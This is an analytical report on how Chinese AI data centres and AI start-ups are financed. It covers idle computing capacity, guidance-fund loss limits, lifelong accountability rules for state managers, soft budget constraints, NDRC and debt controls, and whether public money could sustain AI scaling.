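China had the money to build data centres. In May 2024 Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far northeast, signed a deal with a construction company for a 14-billion-yuan data centre that would use only Chinese suppliers. That is about 23 times the budget of the Xuchang centre. The deal does not mean the money was spent, but it shows that a very large project could find a partner even in an unlikely place. Individual owners ran short of money later, when their idle centres earned no income to pay for new chips or better software.

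In 2024 too few customers wanted to rent chips for training. By late 2026 a general lack of demand could not explain idle chips, because it would also have pushed down H100 rents. Xie estimates that renting provides only 5% of all computing supply, and expects this to reach 30% within three years. If the estimate is right, most capacity belongs to companies that use it themselves, so empty rental centres are weak evidence of how busy the rest is.

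The idle centres are better evidence of poor allocation. In the hypothetical centre with 90 racks of servers, customers leave the equivalent of 43 leased racks idle. If the operator could resell half of that idle time, the equivalent number of racks in use would rise from 27 to 48.5, an increase of 80% without any new chips. This works only if other customers can run their software on those chips and don't all want them during the same busy hours.

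Better allocation cannot solve the shortage of advanced chips, and local governments cannot simply buy the restricted Nvidia chips that customers prefer. They can hire engineers to make Chinese chips more useful, as China Telecom did in Guangdong, but these engineers are scarce and every new centre competes for them.

By 2026, the equipment that investors bought in 2023 was about three years old, the age at which ChinaTalk assumes owners will replace AI chips. The rise in H100 rents shows that a good chip can keep its value for longer when few replacements are available. The much older V100s in Xuchang's plan are less likely to benefit from such a shortage.

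## Who bears the losses, and which rules allow them

When a computing centre stands idle or an AI start-up fails, years can pass before anyone records the loss. Contracts determine which investor or lender is supposed to bear it. Two sets of rules affect whether the official in charge admits the loss. One directs public funds to tolerate failure, and the other punishes managers who lose state assets.

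### When a fund's investment fails

CSET's *Chinese Government Guidance Funds* says the funds are usually limited partnerships, in which a manager picks the investments and the other investors supply the money and take the profits or losses. Suppose a city supplied 20% of a sub-fund, state companies 50% and private investors 30%. If the sub-fund loses a 50-million-yuan investment, the city loses 10 million, the state companies 25 million and the private investors 15 million. The founder of the company that received the investment may have to repay some of the 50 million if a redemption clause makes them personally liable, but few founders have that much money.

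The city may have borrowed its share. In June 2025 Beijing's municipal government became the first to sell special-purpose bonds to finance its guidance fund, and in August Jiangsu province announced plans to raise 9 billion yuan the same way, according to Trivium China (2025). If a start-up fails, the local government still has to repay the bondholders, using returns from the fund's other investments and, if those fall short, the local budget.

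### When a computing centre cannot pay its debts

The Xuchang centre shows how a local project's losses could pass from its owner to the city. The company that owns the centre put in 105 million yuan, which it would lose first. About 358 million yuan came from new special-purpose bonds. Three-quarters of the principal is due in years 11 to 15, at roughly 54 million yuan a year. If rents by then covered only running costs, the city would have to find that money in its budget or borrow again. Bondholders would still be paid in full, because the province owes them the money.

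The Postal Savings Bank, which planned to lend the project 120 million yuan at about 4%, would have less protection. It could give the project longer to repay, as banks often do for local financing vehicles. If it also halved the interest rate, it would lose up to 2.4 million yuan a year in interest, but it might avoid classifying the loan as bad.

When the centre pays its suppliers late, they in effect lend it money without having agreed to. The centre's biggest running cost is the upkeep of equipment and cloud services, at 133 million yuan a year. If outside firms did all this work and the centre paid them six months late, it would in effect borrow 66 million yuan from them without interest. Small suppliers might put up with late payment because they want the city's next contract.

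### When a state company earns too little

A state company can also cost its owners money while reporting a profit. This happens when it earns less than its cost of capital, which is the return that shareholders and lenders could expect from an equally risky investment elsewhere. Suppose China Mobile spent 100 billion yuan of its own cash on AI equipment and earned 2% a year, when shareholders could have expected 7% elsewhere. It would report a profit of 2 billion yuan a year on the equipment, but that would be 5 billion less than shareholders could have expected. Outside investors, who own about 30% of the company, would bear 1.5 billion of that shortfall.

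Low returns are common among large state companies. Those owned by the central government made 2.5 trillion yuan of pre-tax profit in 2025 on more than 95 trillion yuan of assets, according to 环球网. That is a return of about 2.6%, though it would be higher if interest payments were not deducted. A few poor AI investments would hardly show in an average this low.

### How much loss the rules tolerate

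Chinese officials call the practice of excusing honest investment mistakes error tolerance (容错). In its January 2025 guidance, the General Office of the State Council wrote that "normal investment risks shall be tolerated". It told governments to assess funds over their whole life, not simply by the profit or loss of one project or one year. It also encouraged them to excuse managers who had followed the rules and properly vetted the investment.

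The guidance doesn't define a normal risk or set a maximum loss, and it leaves for later the standards and procedures for excusing managers. In May 2025, *Certain Policy Measures to Accelerate the Construction of the Science and Technology Finance System*, issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and other central bodies, applied the same whole-life approach to state-owned venture capital firms. It also encouraged banks to try similar protection for staff who make technology loans.

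Local governments have set the missing numerical limits on losses. The table takes Nanshan's limit from *Bold step to innovation* (Li, 2025) and Huangpu's from *Guangzhou Development District (Huangpu District), Implementing Rules for Direct Equity Investment* (Mok, 2025). The other limits come from the cities' own documents: *关于进一步推动国资基金投早投小投硬科技投长期的若干措施* (2026) for Dongguan, *合肥市种子基金设立与运营方案* (2025) for Hefei and *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025) for Xiamen.

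| Place | What the limit covers | Maximum tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nanshan district, Shenzhen | One investment by a 500-million-yuan fund | 100% |
| Huangpu district, Guangzhou | One direct investment in a very young company | 100% |
| Dongguan | A whole angel fund, for the youngest companies | 80% |
| Dongguan | A whole venture fund | 50% |
| Dongguan | One large stake bought in a Hong Kong share listing | 50% |
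| Hefei | The city's seed fund | 60% |
| Xiamen | Government investment funds | 30%, or 50% for venture funds |

Any shareholder can lose an entire stake, so a 100% loss limit on one investment is less extreme than it sounds. Huangpu district's stakes are also small, since its application guide normally limits them to 2 million yuan in a seed-stage company and 5 million yuan at the slightly later angel stage. Nanshan's investment company has backed Lanxin Computing, which designs high-performance chips.

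Limits on whole funds allow much bigger losses. Dongguan can supply up to 80% of an angel sub-fund. If it supplied that share of a 1 billion yuan sub-fund and the sub-fund lost 80% of its money, the city would lose 640 million yuan.

Only Xiamen's document explains how to calculate the loss percentage, as actual investment losses divided by the total invested. It does not specify whether profits on other companies offset the losses, so a fund that lost 40% of its money on failed companies could exceed the ordinary 30% limit even if it was profitable overall.

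Hefei raised its loss limit from 50% to 60% in 2025, noting that Chengdu's high-tech zone allowed up to 80%. But before the city excuses a loss, managers now also have to show that the investment fits its industrial plans and that they acted to limit the damage. Hefei dropped a wrong choice of technology from its list of excusable causes, though managers could still argue that the loss came from industry risk.

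If Hefei's seed fund lost the full 60% its rules allow, its gains on successful companies would probably not cover the loss, because founders can buy back most of the fund's stake cheaply. Suppose the fund invests 100 million yuan and loses 60 million. After six years, the founders of the surviving companies use their right to buy back 80% of the fund's shares at cost plus 6% simple interest a year. The fund receives about 43.5 million yuan and keeps shares that cost it 8 million. To recover its 100 million, it would have to sell those shares for about seven times what it paid. Much of the tolerated loss is therefore a subsidy to start-ups that the city hopes to recover through jobs and taxes.

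All these limits apply to funds that buy shares. They don't excuse losses at a city company that borrowed to build a computing centre and cannot find customers.

### The rules against losing state assets

Guidance funds are usually cautious because of strict supervision of state assets, according to Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025). A fund manager at a state company can be subject to both this supervision and the error-tolerance rules. For instance, a city-owned company runs Hefei's seed fund.

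Since 2018, heads of central state companies have faced lifelong accountability for important decisions that cause significant losses, according to China Daily's *Lifelong accountability system for the heads of State-owned enterprises*. New measures took effect in January 2026. They list 98 situations in which managers can be held responsible and class any loss of 50 million yuan or more as "major" (Ren, 2025, *New moves to tighten oversight at SOEs*).

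In April 2026 the State Council introduced similar rules for government officials, making them accountable for life for their decisions on government investment. The main aim was to reduce local debt risks, according to Caixin's *China Imposes Lifetime Accountability for Officials' Investment Decisions* (2026). An official who approves a computing centre may therefore have to answer for it years later, even after moving to another post.

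In June 2026, the southwestern province of Yunnan issued detailed rules for its own state companies, *云南省省属企业违规经营投资责任追究实施办法* (2026). The rules class a loss of 10 million yuan or more as major. A manager directly responsible for a major loss can lose the post, a full year's performance pay and three years of longer-term bonuses, and may be banned for life from senior jobs at the province's companies. Managers remain liable for such losses after they retire.

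A loss alone is not an offence under these rules; investigators must also show that the manager broke a rule or neglected a duty. But those duties include analysing risks properly before investing, and after a project fails it is easy to point to a risk that the analysis missed.

Yunnan also excuses honest failures in innovation and emerging industries, but only if they cause no major loss. Suppose one of its state companies runs a fund of 1 billion yuan and loses 30 million on a start-up. The loss is 3% of the fund, far below every limit in the table, but three times Yunnan's 10 million yuan threshold for a major loss. The manager could not use the innovation exemption and would have to rely on having broken no rules.

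This conflict is one reason investors doubted an earlier attempt to encourage risk-taking. Guangdong province eased its assessment of state-owned venture capital firms from October 2024. Caixin's *Guangdong to Encourage Investment by State-Owned Venture Capital Firms With New Rules* (2024) reported some scepticism about whether the change would work, along with calls for more detailed guidelines on accountability.

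白玮东 and 郭振雄 (2026), in *"量质双升"*, concluded that strict accountability raised both the quantity and the quality of investment by Chinese state companies. Managers may choose projects more carefully when they expect to answer for them, but they could also be more reluctant to sell the ones that go wrong.

### Why officials keep failed assets

Yunnan's rules punish managers who sell state assets too cheaply in breach of fair-trading rules, and also those who fail to cut losses when a project's circumstances change. Waiting probably still feels safer than selling. A sale leaves a record of the price, the date and who signed, and it can look corrupt if the buyer later makes a profit. The loss from waiting is only an estimate until someone sells.

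Error tolerance gives managers another reason to wait. If the government will judge a fund over its whole life, a manager can reasonably argue that it is too early to call an investment a failure. Hefei's seed fund has a 30-year life, though it should normally sell each stake within eight years. Dongguan allows angel funds to run for 20 years.

Management fees can have the same effect. Hefei pays its fund manager 2% a year on the balance of investments from earlier years. The fund can put at most 4 million yuan into one company, and a stake of that size earns the manager 80,000 yuan a year. That fee presumably stops if the manager writes off the stake.

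By delaying the sale of computing equipment, a state company can also turn an embarrassing loss into a routine expense. Suppose it buys AI servers for 100 million yuan and spreads the cost over five years. After one year their book value is 80 million, but a buyer offers only 40 million. If the company accepts, it records a loss of 40 million. If it keeps the servers idle for four more years, depreciation reduces their book value to zero, and selling them as scrap for 2 million produces a small gain.

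The public is 38 million yuan worse off than if the company had accepted the offer, though no manager has recorded a loss on a sale. Auditors could prevent this by making the company write down the servers earlier. But waiting is reasonable if the owner expects rents to recover, as they did for Nvidia H100s in 2026.

Some cities have tried to make it easier to admit a loss. Hefei reviews its seed fund's losses every year and can write off those from bankruptcies and lawful sales of shares. Xiamen can exclude losses within its limits from a state company's performance assessment, provided the managers did their duty. Dongguan made its discipline and audit authorities partly responsible for carrying out its tolerance rules. Their involvement could matter more than the percentages, because they might otherwise investigate the losses.

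State funds sell when they can get a good price. Bamboo Works' *China’s chip consolidation accelerates with SMIC, Hua Hong buyouts* reports that the funds are under strong pressure to free up money for new government priorities, and that two state-backed investors sold 17.9% of the chip-equipment maker Kingsemi to a larger rival. China had 93 semiconductor mergers and acquisitions in the first nine months of 2025, up from 70 a year earlier. The owners of weak chip companies have been much slower to sell, which has stalled some mergers.

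### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain how state firms behaved in socialist economies. He saw that governments repeatedly rescued these firms with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, whereas a firm with a hard budget constraint closes if it keeps spending more than it earns. Managers who expected a rescue had less reason to control costs and more reason to ask for new investment.

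Kornai emphasised that governments want to protect their firms. In 1995 Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that a lender who cares only about money can create the same problem. In their model, the lender cannot tell good projects from bad ones at the start. A good project pays off after one round of finance, while a bad one needs a second.

Call the cost of the two rounds C₁ and C₂, and the bad project's eventual income R. The problem arises when

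**C₂ < R < C₁ + C₂**

Suppose a city spends 100 million yuan on a computing centre, then finds that it needs another 60 million for networking and software. The centre will earn 90 million over its life, after running costs, but only if the city pays the extra 60 million. Paying it reduces the city's total loss from 100 million to 70 million, but the city would not have built the centre if it had known all this at the start.

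A project's sponsor often knows more about it than the city does. A sponsor who gains from opening a centre but suffers if the city abandons it will propose a weak project only if the city is likely to provide more money later. The city could discourage such proposals by promising never to fund a second round, but the sponsor has little reason to believe this promise because keeping it would cost the city another 30 million yuan.

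Dewatripont and Maskin suggested that smaller, separate lenders could make the promise more believable. If the first lender cannot afford the second round, the sponsor has to persuade a new lender who knows less about the project. Chinese projects have many separate sources of money, but a local government often backs several of them. A bank that expects the city to support its own company can lend again without examining the computing centre closely.

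In their model, strict lending also has a drawback, because lenders may turn down projects that are slow but very profitable. CXMT looked like a bad project in 2023, and it survived because Hefei was willing to keep funding it. That willingness could also have kept a hopeless factory open, and at the time it would have been hard to tell the two apart.

### Does it describe China's AI investment?

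The idea fits some organisations much better than others. It fits local financing vehicles well because lenders keep refinancing them, expecting local governments to help.

Most AI start-ups cannot count on the state to cover their losses. Tens of thousands have closed, and most of them probably never had a government shareholder to rescue them. A redemption clause can still personally ruin a founder who has taken public money. Developers also cancelled more than 100 data-centre projects in 2024, and Wuhan let its failed chip factory close after a district government had taken it over.

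Most private Chinese AI companies therefore face hard budget constraints, while the state companies and local governments that build much of the infrastructure face softer ones. High failure rates among small private firms do not show whether weak computing centres stay open too long. A stricter test would compare otherwise similar projects to see whether the state-backed ones close later.

*Chinese Industrial Policy*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that failures greatly outnumber successes in industries such as semiconductors and aircraft. IGCC's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* emphasises what local governments have achieved, including CXMT, YMTC and the Shenzhen-backed equipment maker SiCarrier. Both can be right, because one very successful investment, such as Hefei's in CXMT, can pay for many failures.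 But that profit belongs to Hefei and doesn't repay the debts of a city whose project failed.

### What industrial policy costs the economy

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), published by the International Monetary Fund, estimates that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries together cost about 4% of GDP a year. The estimate covers Chinese industrial policy as a whole, of which AI computing is a small part.

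China publishes no official total, so the economists used listed companies' accounts and land sale records. NewsDay's *The hidden costs of China’s industrial policy*, a column about the research, says that the data cover 2010 to 2023 and that companies report cash subsidies in their income statements. For cheap loans and land, the economists had to estimate the discount.

The total for 2023 was 4.4% of GDP, including 2.0% in cash subsidies, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China’s Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. The total comes to about 5.5 trillion yuan. The draft plan for AI data centres that Bloomberg described would cost 400 billion yuan a year, about 7% of that amount.

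Most of the 4% is a transfer, not a loss to the economy. If the government gives a company 100 million yuan, the money moves from taxpayers to the company. The economy loses when the money leads companies to use workers, machines and land less productively than others would have.

To estimate that loss, Garcia-Macia and colleagues used a model to relate government support to how labour and capital were spread across a broad sample of firms. They found that subsidies tended to cause overproduction, while trade and regulatory barriers held production back. Together, the policies lowered China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%. This is a reduction in the level of output, not in its annual growth rate.

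These figures are little help in judging whether AI computing centres are worth building. The four kinds of support don't include government share purchases, so they probably miss most losses of the guidance funds and the Big Fund. The productivity estimate also leaves out the value of having domestic chips when foreign ones are unavailable, which is one of Beijing's main reasons for paying.

The IMF's *Industrial Policy Can Lift Productivity* (2025) found that industries targeted by governments in other countries also tended to do slightly better, especially where institutions were strong. But in the IMF's simulations, the targeted industries drew resources away from others, which shrank and became less productive. In Chinese AI, the scarcest of those resources may be engineers who can make domestic chips work well.

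## When Beijing stops covering failure

In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province in China should be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He was speaking at the Central Urban Work Conference, held in Beijing on 14 and 15 July, according to Xinhua's *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development* (2025). The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran the remark on its front page that Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked the remark to worries about falling prices at home and trade tensions abroad.

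Xi was objecting to provinces copying each other. Three months earlier he had told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to plan more computing infrastructure, according to a translation by CSET (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that in a later speech he called AI epoch-making but warned ministers not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once".

### The controls and their original wording

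The NDRC had started to act before Xi spoke. In spring 2025 it joined MIIT and the National Data Administration in ordering a national survey of computing capacity. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) passed the order on to companies in mid-April and gave them less than a week to respond. They had to report every centre they had built, were building or planned as of 31 March, along with its investment, rack-up rate and share of Chinese chips. The notice's list of topics does not include how heavily the chips were used.

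The NDRC also tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones, according to the Reuters story in Malay Mail. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that new projects would have to meet a minimum utilisation ratio and have a contract with a buyer of computing power. The source did not give the thresholds, and the NDRC does not appear to have published them.

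Two better-known limits, of 60% and 50%, come from the July 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*. The Strategist describes both as utilisation rules, but in the original they apply to the share of racks filled, which is a much looser standard.

| Limit | As The Strategist describes it | In the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | All data centres should be at least 60% utilised | Racks across the whole country should be at least 60% full by the end of 2025 |
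| 50% | No large new data centres in cities whose existing ones operate below 50% | In principle, no large new data centres in cities where existing ones have been open for over a year and less than half the racks are full |

The 60% figure is therefore a national target, and an individual centre can miss it without breaking any rule. MIIT's plan for 2021 to 2023 already aimed to raise average utilisation above 60% by the end of 2023, according to 杨洁's *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展* (2021).

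The 50% rule does apply to particular cities, but it restricts only large data centres, which Chinese officials normally define as having at least 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. The Xuchang centre's 600 racks, at roughly 8 kilowatts each, equal about 1,900 standard ones, so a city with mostly empty racks could still have planned a centre of that size. The 2025 ban on local involvement in small projects might close this gap, depending on how the NDRC defines "small".

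Purchase contracts could be a tougher test if officials count the income they bring in rather than the racks they fill. China Mobile and a software company agreed to take 400 of the 600 racks at Xuchang's centre, probably enough to pass a test based on racks. But their rent would come to only 42 million yuan a year, because most of the planned income was from cloud services. That is 17% of what the centre could earn when full, so the project would probably fail a test based on income.

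A purchase contract does little to reduce the public's risk if the buyer is another company that the same city owns. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments build without considering real demand because they expect the government and state companies to buy the capacity.

The rule on location has become stricter. Under the 2024 plan, developers of large centres were told to give priority to the clusters in the eight national hubs. By November 2025, new large centres had to be in those clusters, at least in principle, according to 中国能源报 (2025), an energy newspaper. Officials also planned to merge or retire small, scattered and inefficient centres faster.

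### Cancelled projects and new ones

Reuters counted 11 cancelled data-centre projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, about six times as many per year. But state investment in these centres had also risen about tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, based on Reuters' review of procurement documents. With so many more projects under way, the share cancelled may not have risen.

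The NDRC's new controls probably caused few of these cancellations. They applied to projects planned after 20 March 2025, when about 14 of the 18 months had passed. Falling demand for chip rental had given developers enough reason to cancel.

Building continued after the controls came in. By the end of March 2026, a year after the survey's reference date, national AI capacity had grown to 2.5 times its earlier level, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) counted more than 158 data-centre contracts worth over 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026. Their number and total value were both over 18% higher than a year earlier. The count is incomplete and covers public tenders in general, so it does not show how much of the growth came from local governments.

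The county and town projects that Chen describes are better evidence about local governments, and they fit the rules to different degrees. Jiashan, the county next to Shanghai, is in one of the designated clusters, so its 5-billion-yuan centre is where Beijing wants large centres to be. Shatian, the town in Dongguan with a 100-billion-yuan plan, is outside Guangdong's cluster, which is at Shaoguan in the north of the province. The authorities announced the Shatian project in July 2026, about eight months after the stricter location rule appeared, so they either expected an exception or did not think the rule would stop them.

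Officials were still repeating Xi's warning at the end of 2026. On 25 November the Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, published an article urging localities not to all rush into computing at once. The next day, Yicai's editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026) blamed distorted local incentives, including tax revenue and GDP. It argued that many city-owned companies finance computing centres with debt as if they were ordinary infrastructure with a steady income, and buy chips without checking who will use them. But many commercial operators write off their equipment quickly because they expect it to become obsolete.

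### The campaign against ruinous competition

The controls on data centres are part of a wider campaign against what Chinese officials call involution (内卷), in which companies compete ever harder for shrinking returns. According to Wang, the campaign's main measures are industry pledges of self-discipline, a draft amendment to the Pricing Law that would bar companies from selling below cost, and a few mergers that the state arranged. Wang concludes that the campaign has achieved nothing meaningful so far.

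A ban on selling below cost would be hard to apply to computing. In the earlier example of a Xuchang-type centre whose rents had halved, customers paid 73 million yuan a year, which covered the running costs of 62 million but only 43% of the full cost including depreciation and interest. If "cost" means running costs, the ban would not affect this centre. If it means full cost, the owner would have to raise prices and would probably lose customers, leaving more chips idle. Beijing is also trying to fill idle centres, so it has reason to define cost as running costs.

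Many industry observers doubt that Beijing wants to stop overcapacity at all. Wang explains that price wars hurt investors but help spread a technology by making it cheaper and forcing companies to improve their products quickly. Competition among Chinese chatbot developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90%. In the first half of 2025, customers of China's public clouds used nearly five times as many tokens as in all of 2024. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, nevertheless called the rush to build models a significant waste of resources, especially computing power.

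This argument for tolerating price wars is much stronger for AI models than for computing centres. A cheap Chinese model can win customers abroad, and its developer can keep improving it. A half-empty centre in a remote county puts downward pressure on other centres' rental prices, but people may not learn much from it about building better chips or models.

### How far debt limits local governments

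Even if the planners approve a project, a city still needs to borrow for it. In 2025 Beijing allowed local governments to issue 4.4 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds, but set aside 800 billion for dealing with hidden debt. The remaining 3.6 trillion had to pay for all other projects, including roads and hospitals. A centre like Xuchang's needs about 358 million yuan of new bonds, so a thousand of them would use about 10% of that money. The national quota therefore leaves room for many computing centres, if provinces choose them over other projects.

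Beijing has made it easier to use bonds for computing. In December 2024 the State Council let provinces count bond money as the owner's capital in computing equipment projects, which helps projects with little cash get bank loans. It also let ten provincial-level governments, including Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, approve their own bond projects, while poorer provinces have less freedom.

Hidden debt is money that a local government has promised to repay outside its legal borrowing limits. A city may not guarantee a computing company's bank loan or promise investors a minimum return. Since 2017 the finance ministry has also forbidden local governments to use service-purchase contracts as disguised borrowing. A city therefore cannot promise to buy a centre's capacity for years so that its owner can borrow against the promise, which limits one way around the NDRC's contract test.

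The strictest limits apply to provinces with the most debt. In late 2023 the State Council told twelve of them to postpone or halt many government-funded projects, as Reuters reported in January 2024:

- Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, which are the four remote western computing hubs
- Chongqing, which shares a hub with Chengdu
- Tianjin, Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang, Guangxi, Yunnan and Qinghai

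Beijing was therefore restraining public investment in the same western provinces where it wanted companies to build data centres. Inner Mongolia's government announced in 2025 that the region had left the list, but Guizhou's finances remained among the weakest in the country. In 2024, Guizhou ranked 30th among China's 31 provincial-level regions for debt relative to revenue and 27th for debt relative to GDP, according to a report by the Taiwanese research institute DSET cited in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026).

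Construction in these provinces continued anyway. In October 2026 several data centres were being built in Qingyang, Gansu. CCTV News, in a report carried by the regional news site Zhejiang Online, said the city had more than 110,000 standard racks in operation and 306 EFLOPS of computing capacity, nearly all of it for AI. Limits on government-funded projects do not stop private companies or the state telecom carriers from investing, and private firms have paid for much of the building in Inner Mongolia. The debt limits seem to affect who owns the new centres more than how many get built.

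Pressure to reduce debt can also push local companies into computing. *算力风暴* (文广垠 and 王龄可, 2025) attributes financing vehicles' move into the business partly to their need to transform themselves. A vehicle needs commercial income to show that it no longer depends on the city, and a computing centre is supposed to provide it. If the centre fails to find customers, the company is left with new debts as well as the old ones.

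### Control shifts to Beijing and the carriers

The location rules, the ban on local involvement in small projects and the debt limits reduce what a city can decide alone. By September 2026, the eight national hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity, according to AGI-Signal's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (2026). This is weaker evidence of central control than it looks, because the hubs include the biggest eastern markets.

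Beijing also wants more say over how existing capacity reaches customers. In June 2025 Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, told an industry conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud", and that the cloud would organise and schedule the work. According to Reuters, MIIT was working with the three state carriers on a network to sell the capacity. A city that had built a centre would still own it and owe the debt on it, but would depend on a national platform for some of its customers.

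The draft 2-trillion-yuan plan of June 2026 would go much further by putting the carriers in charge of most new centres. Upgrades to the power grid could raise the plan's cost substantially, according to TechRadar. Beijing has not adopted the plan. For now, it has tightened its control over where large centres are built without taking on most of their cost.

### Dropping projects without dropping the goal

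Beijing has withdrawn support from some projects, mainly small local ones and large ones in the wrong place, but it still supports the expansion of AI computing. The July 2024 plan discourages large new centres in cities with half-empty racks, but directs local governments to speed up energy reviews and secure power for AI centres in the national layout. In January 2026 Xi recommended better tax policies and more technology finance for the industries of the future, according to a summary by CSIS (2026), an American think tank.

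China's electric-car industry kept growing even as most of its new companies closed. About 500 electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, according to Wang, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink and competition increased in 2020. In 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars. Beijing could similarly let most local computing companies fail and still get the capacity it wants from the survivors, the carriers and the big technology firms.

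So far, though, most of the evidence concerns unfinished centres. These are relatively cheap to cancel, whereas closing a completed centre means admitting that the money spent on its servers is lost. Beijing has mostly encouraged mergers and upgrades for existing centres. In 2025 the NDRC made energy-saving improvements to computing facilities a priority for central-budget investment, so some ageing centres may receive more public money.

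The large bond repayments on centres like Xuchang's will test Beijing's resolve more severely when they fall due. The province owes the bondholders, so Beijing can refuse to help without causing a default as long as the province and the city can find the money elsewhere.

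## Can public money keep Chinese AI scaling going when returns are thin?

Developers improve AI models partly by scaling, which means using ever more computing power to train and run them. Private companies pay for most of the computing behind China's leading models, and so far they earn little from the models themselves. If these companies cut back, the state could replace much of their spending for a few years, but replacing the computing power would be harder because advanced chips are scarce.

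### Who pays for the leading models

The biggest developers fund their AI work from their other businesses. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, earns most of its revenue from online shopping. Tencent, which makes Hunyuan, relies on games, advertising and payments. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double their total a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more cash, including on new equipment, than their businesses brought in. Everlyn and colleagues name ByteDance as the largest spender, but the total excludes it because it publishes no accounts.

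Alibaba and Tencent kept spending heavily in the third quarter. The Alibaba figures below are from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Most of the Tencent figures are from Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, but the free cash flow figure is from 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026).

| July–September 2026 (billion yuan) | Alibaba | Tencent |
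|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 271.5 | 207.3 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 32.6 | 68.1 |
| Capital spending | 50.5 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | −34.5 | −69.1 |

The two private companies' capital spending totaled 132 billion yuan in three months. That is about a third more than the 100 billion yuan per quarter that the draft 2-trillion-yuan state plan would provide if officials spread it evenly over five years. Some of the companies' spending is not on AI, but both attribute most of the increase to AI.

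Capital spending also excludes much of what Tencent pays for computing. Its free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan, but would have been 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing capacity, so those payments must have come to about 86 billion yuan, more than its capital spending. Tencent counts them in operating cash flow rather than capital spending, which suggests that much of the money was for rented capacity.

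Start-ups have no shopping or games business to pay for their chips. According to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, they rent computing power from private cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and some are beginning to build data centres. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, has advertised for someone to buy cloud capacity.

Public money reaches these start-ups mainly through share purchases. Wang writes that state investors have led some of the AI industry's largest funding rounds. Even so, government bodies indirectly held only 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company when WireScreen traced its shareholders. Start-ups can use state investors' money to rent chips from Alibaba or ByteDance, so if those two companies cut spending, state-backed firms would also have less capacity available.

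### Why the models earn so little

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese companies sell app subscriptions, access to models, services for companies and governments, and licences. They also benefit indirectly when AI brings in cloud customers or advertising.

Low prices are one reason for the gap, and high running costs make it worse. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in remarks carried by 中国证券报 that an internet company can serve one more user for very little, because the main cost is bandwidth and the user's own device does most of the computing. But every answer from an AI model uses the provider's chips. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, doubts that advertising alone can cover that cost.

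Alibaba reported that its AI laboratory and apps, including the Qwen chatbot, had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted operating loss of 10.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan they earned. The loss was three times that of a year earlier, but down from 13.9 billion yuan in the previous quarter.

Renting out chips can be profitable in China even when developing models is not. Alibaba's cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the same quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Part of its growth came from the AI laboratory's demand for computing, so some of the laboratory's costs are the cloud unit's revenue. Together, the two units lost about 1.7 billion yuan.

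The profit from investing in AI computing depends on how long the chips last. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the investment to pay for itself within three years. If the owner has to replace the chips after about three years, as ChinaTalk assumes, the owner has little time left to make a profit. An owner who can rent them out for five years makes much more.

Alibaba's total profit is a poor guide here. Its net profit tripled to 64.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, but it also recorded 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment income, mostly because its shareholdings had risen in value. One quarter earlier, its profit had fallen by 76% while capital spending rose by 75%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026).

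The largest companies can probably keep spending for some time. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about US$10 billion) of new shares in August 2026 to pay for AI, roughly equal to its capital spending in the previous quarter. It expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and positive cash flow after that. Tencent expects to stay near its peak spending through 2027 and then benefit from cheaper equipment. Executives have good reason to give shareholders reassuring forecasts, but both companies can also draw on large profits from older businesses.

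### What the state could take over

The state would find it easiest to keep building data-centre sites and power lines. The telecom carriers already own many data centres, and Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year. The power-grid companies, which are also state-owned, plan to invest 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, according to Everlyn and colleagues. That is two and a half times the amount in the draft AI plan, although the grid serves the whole economy.

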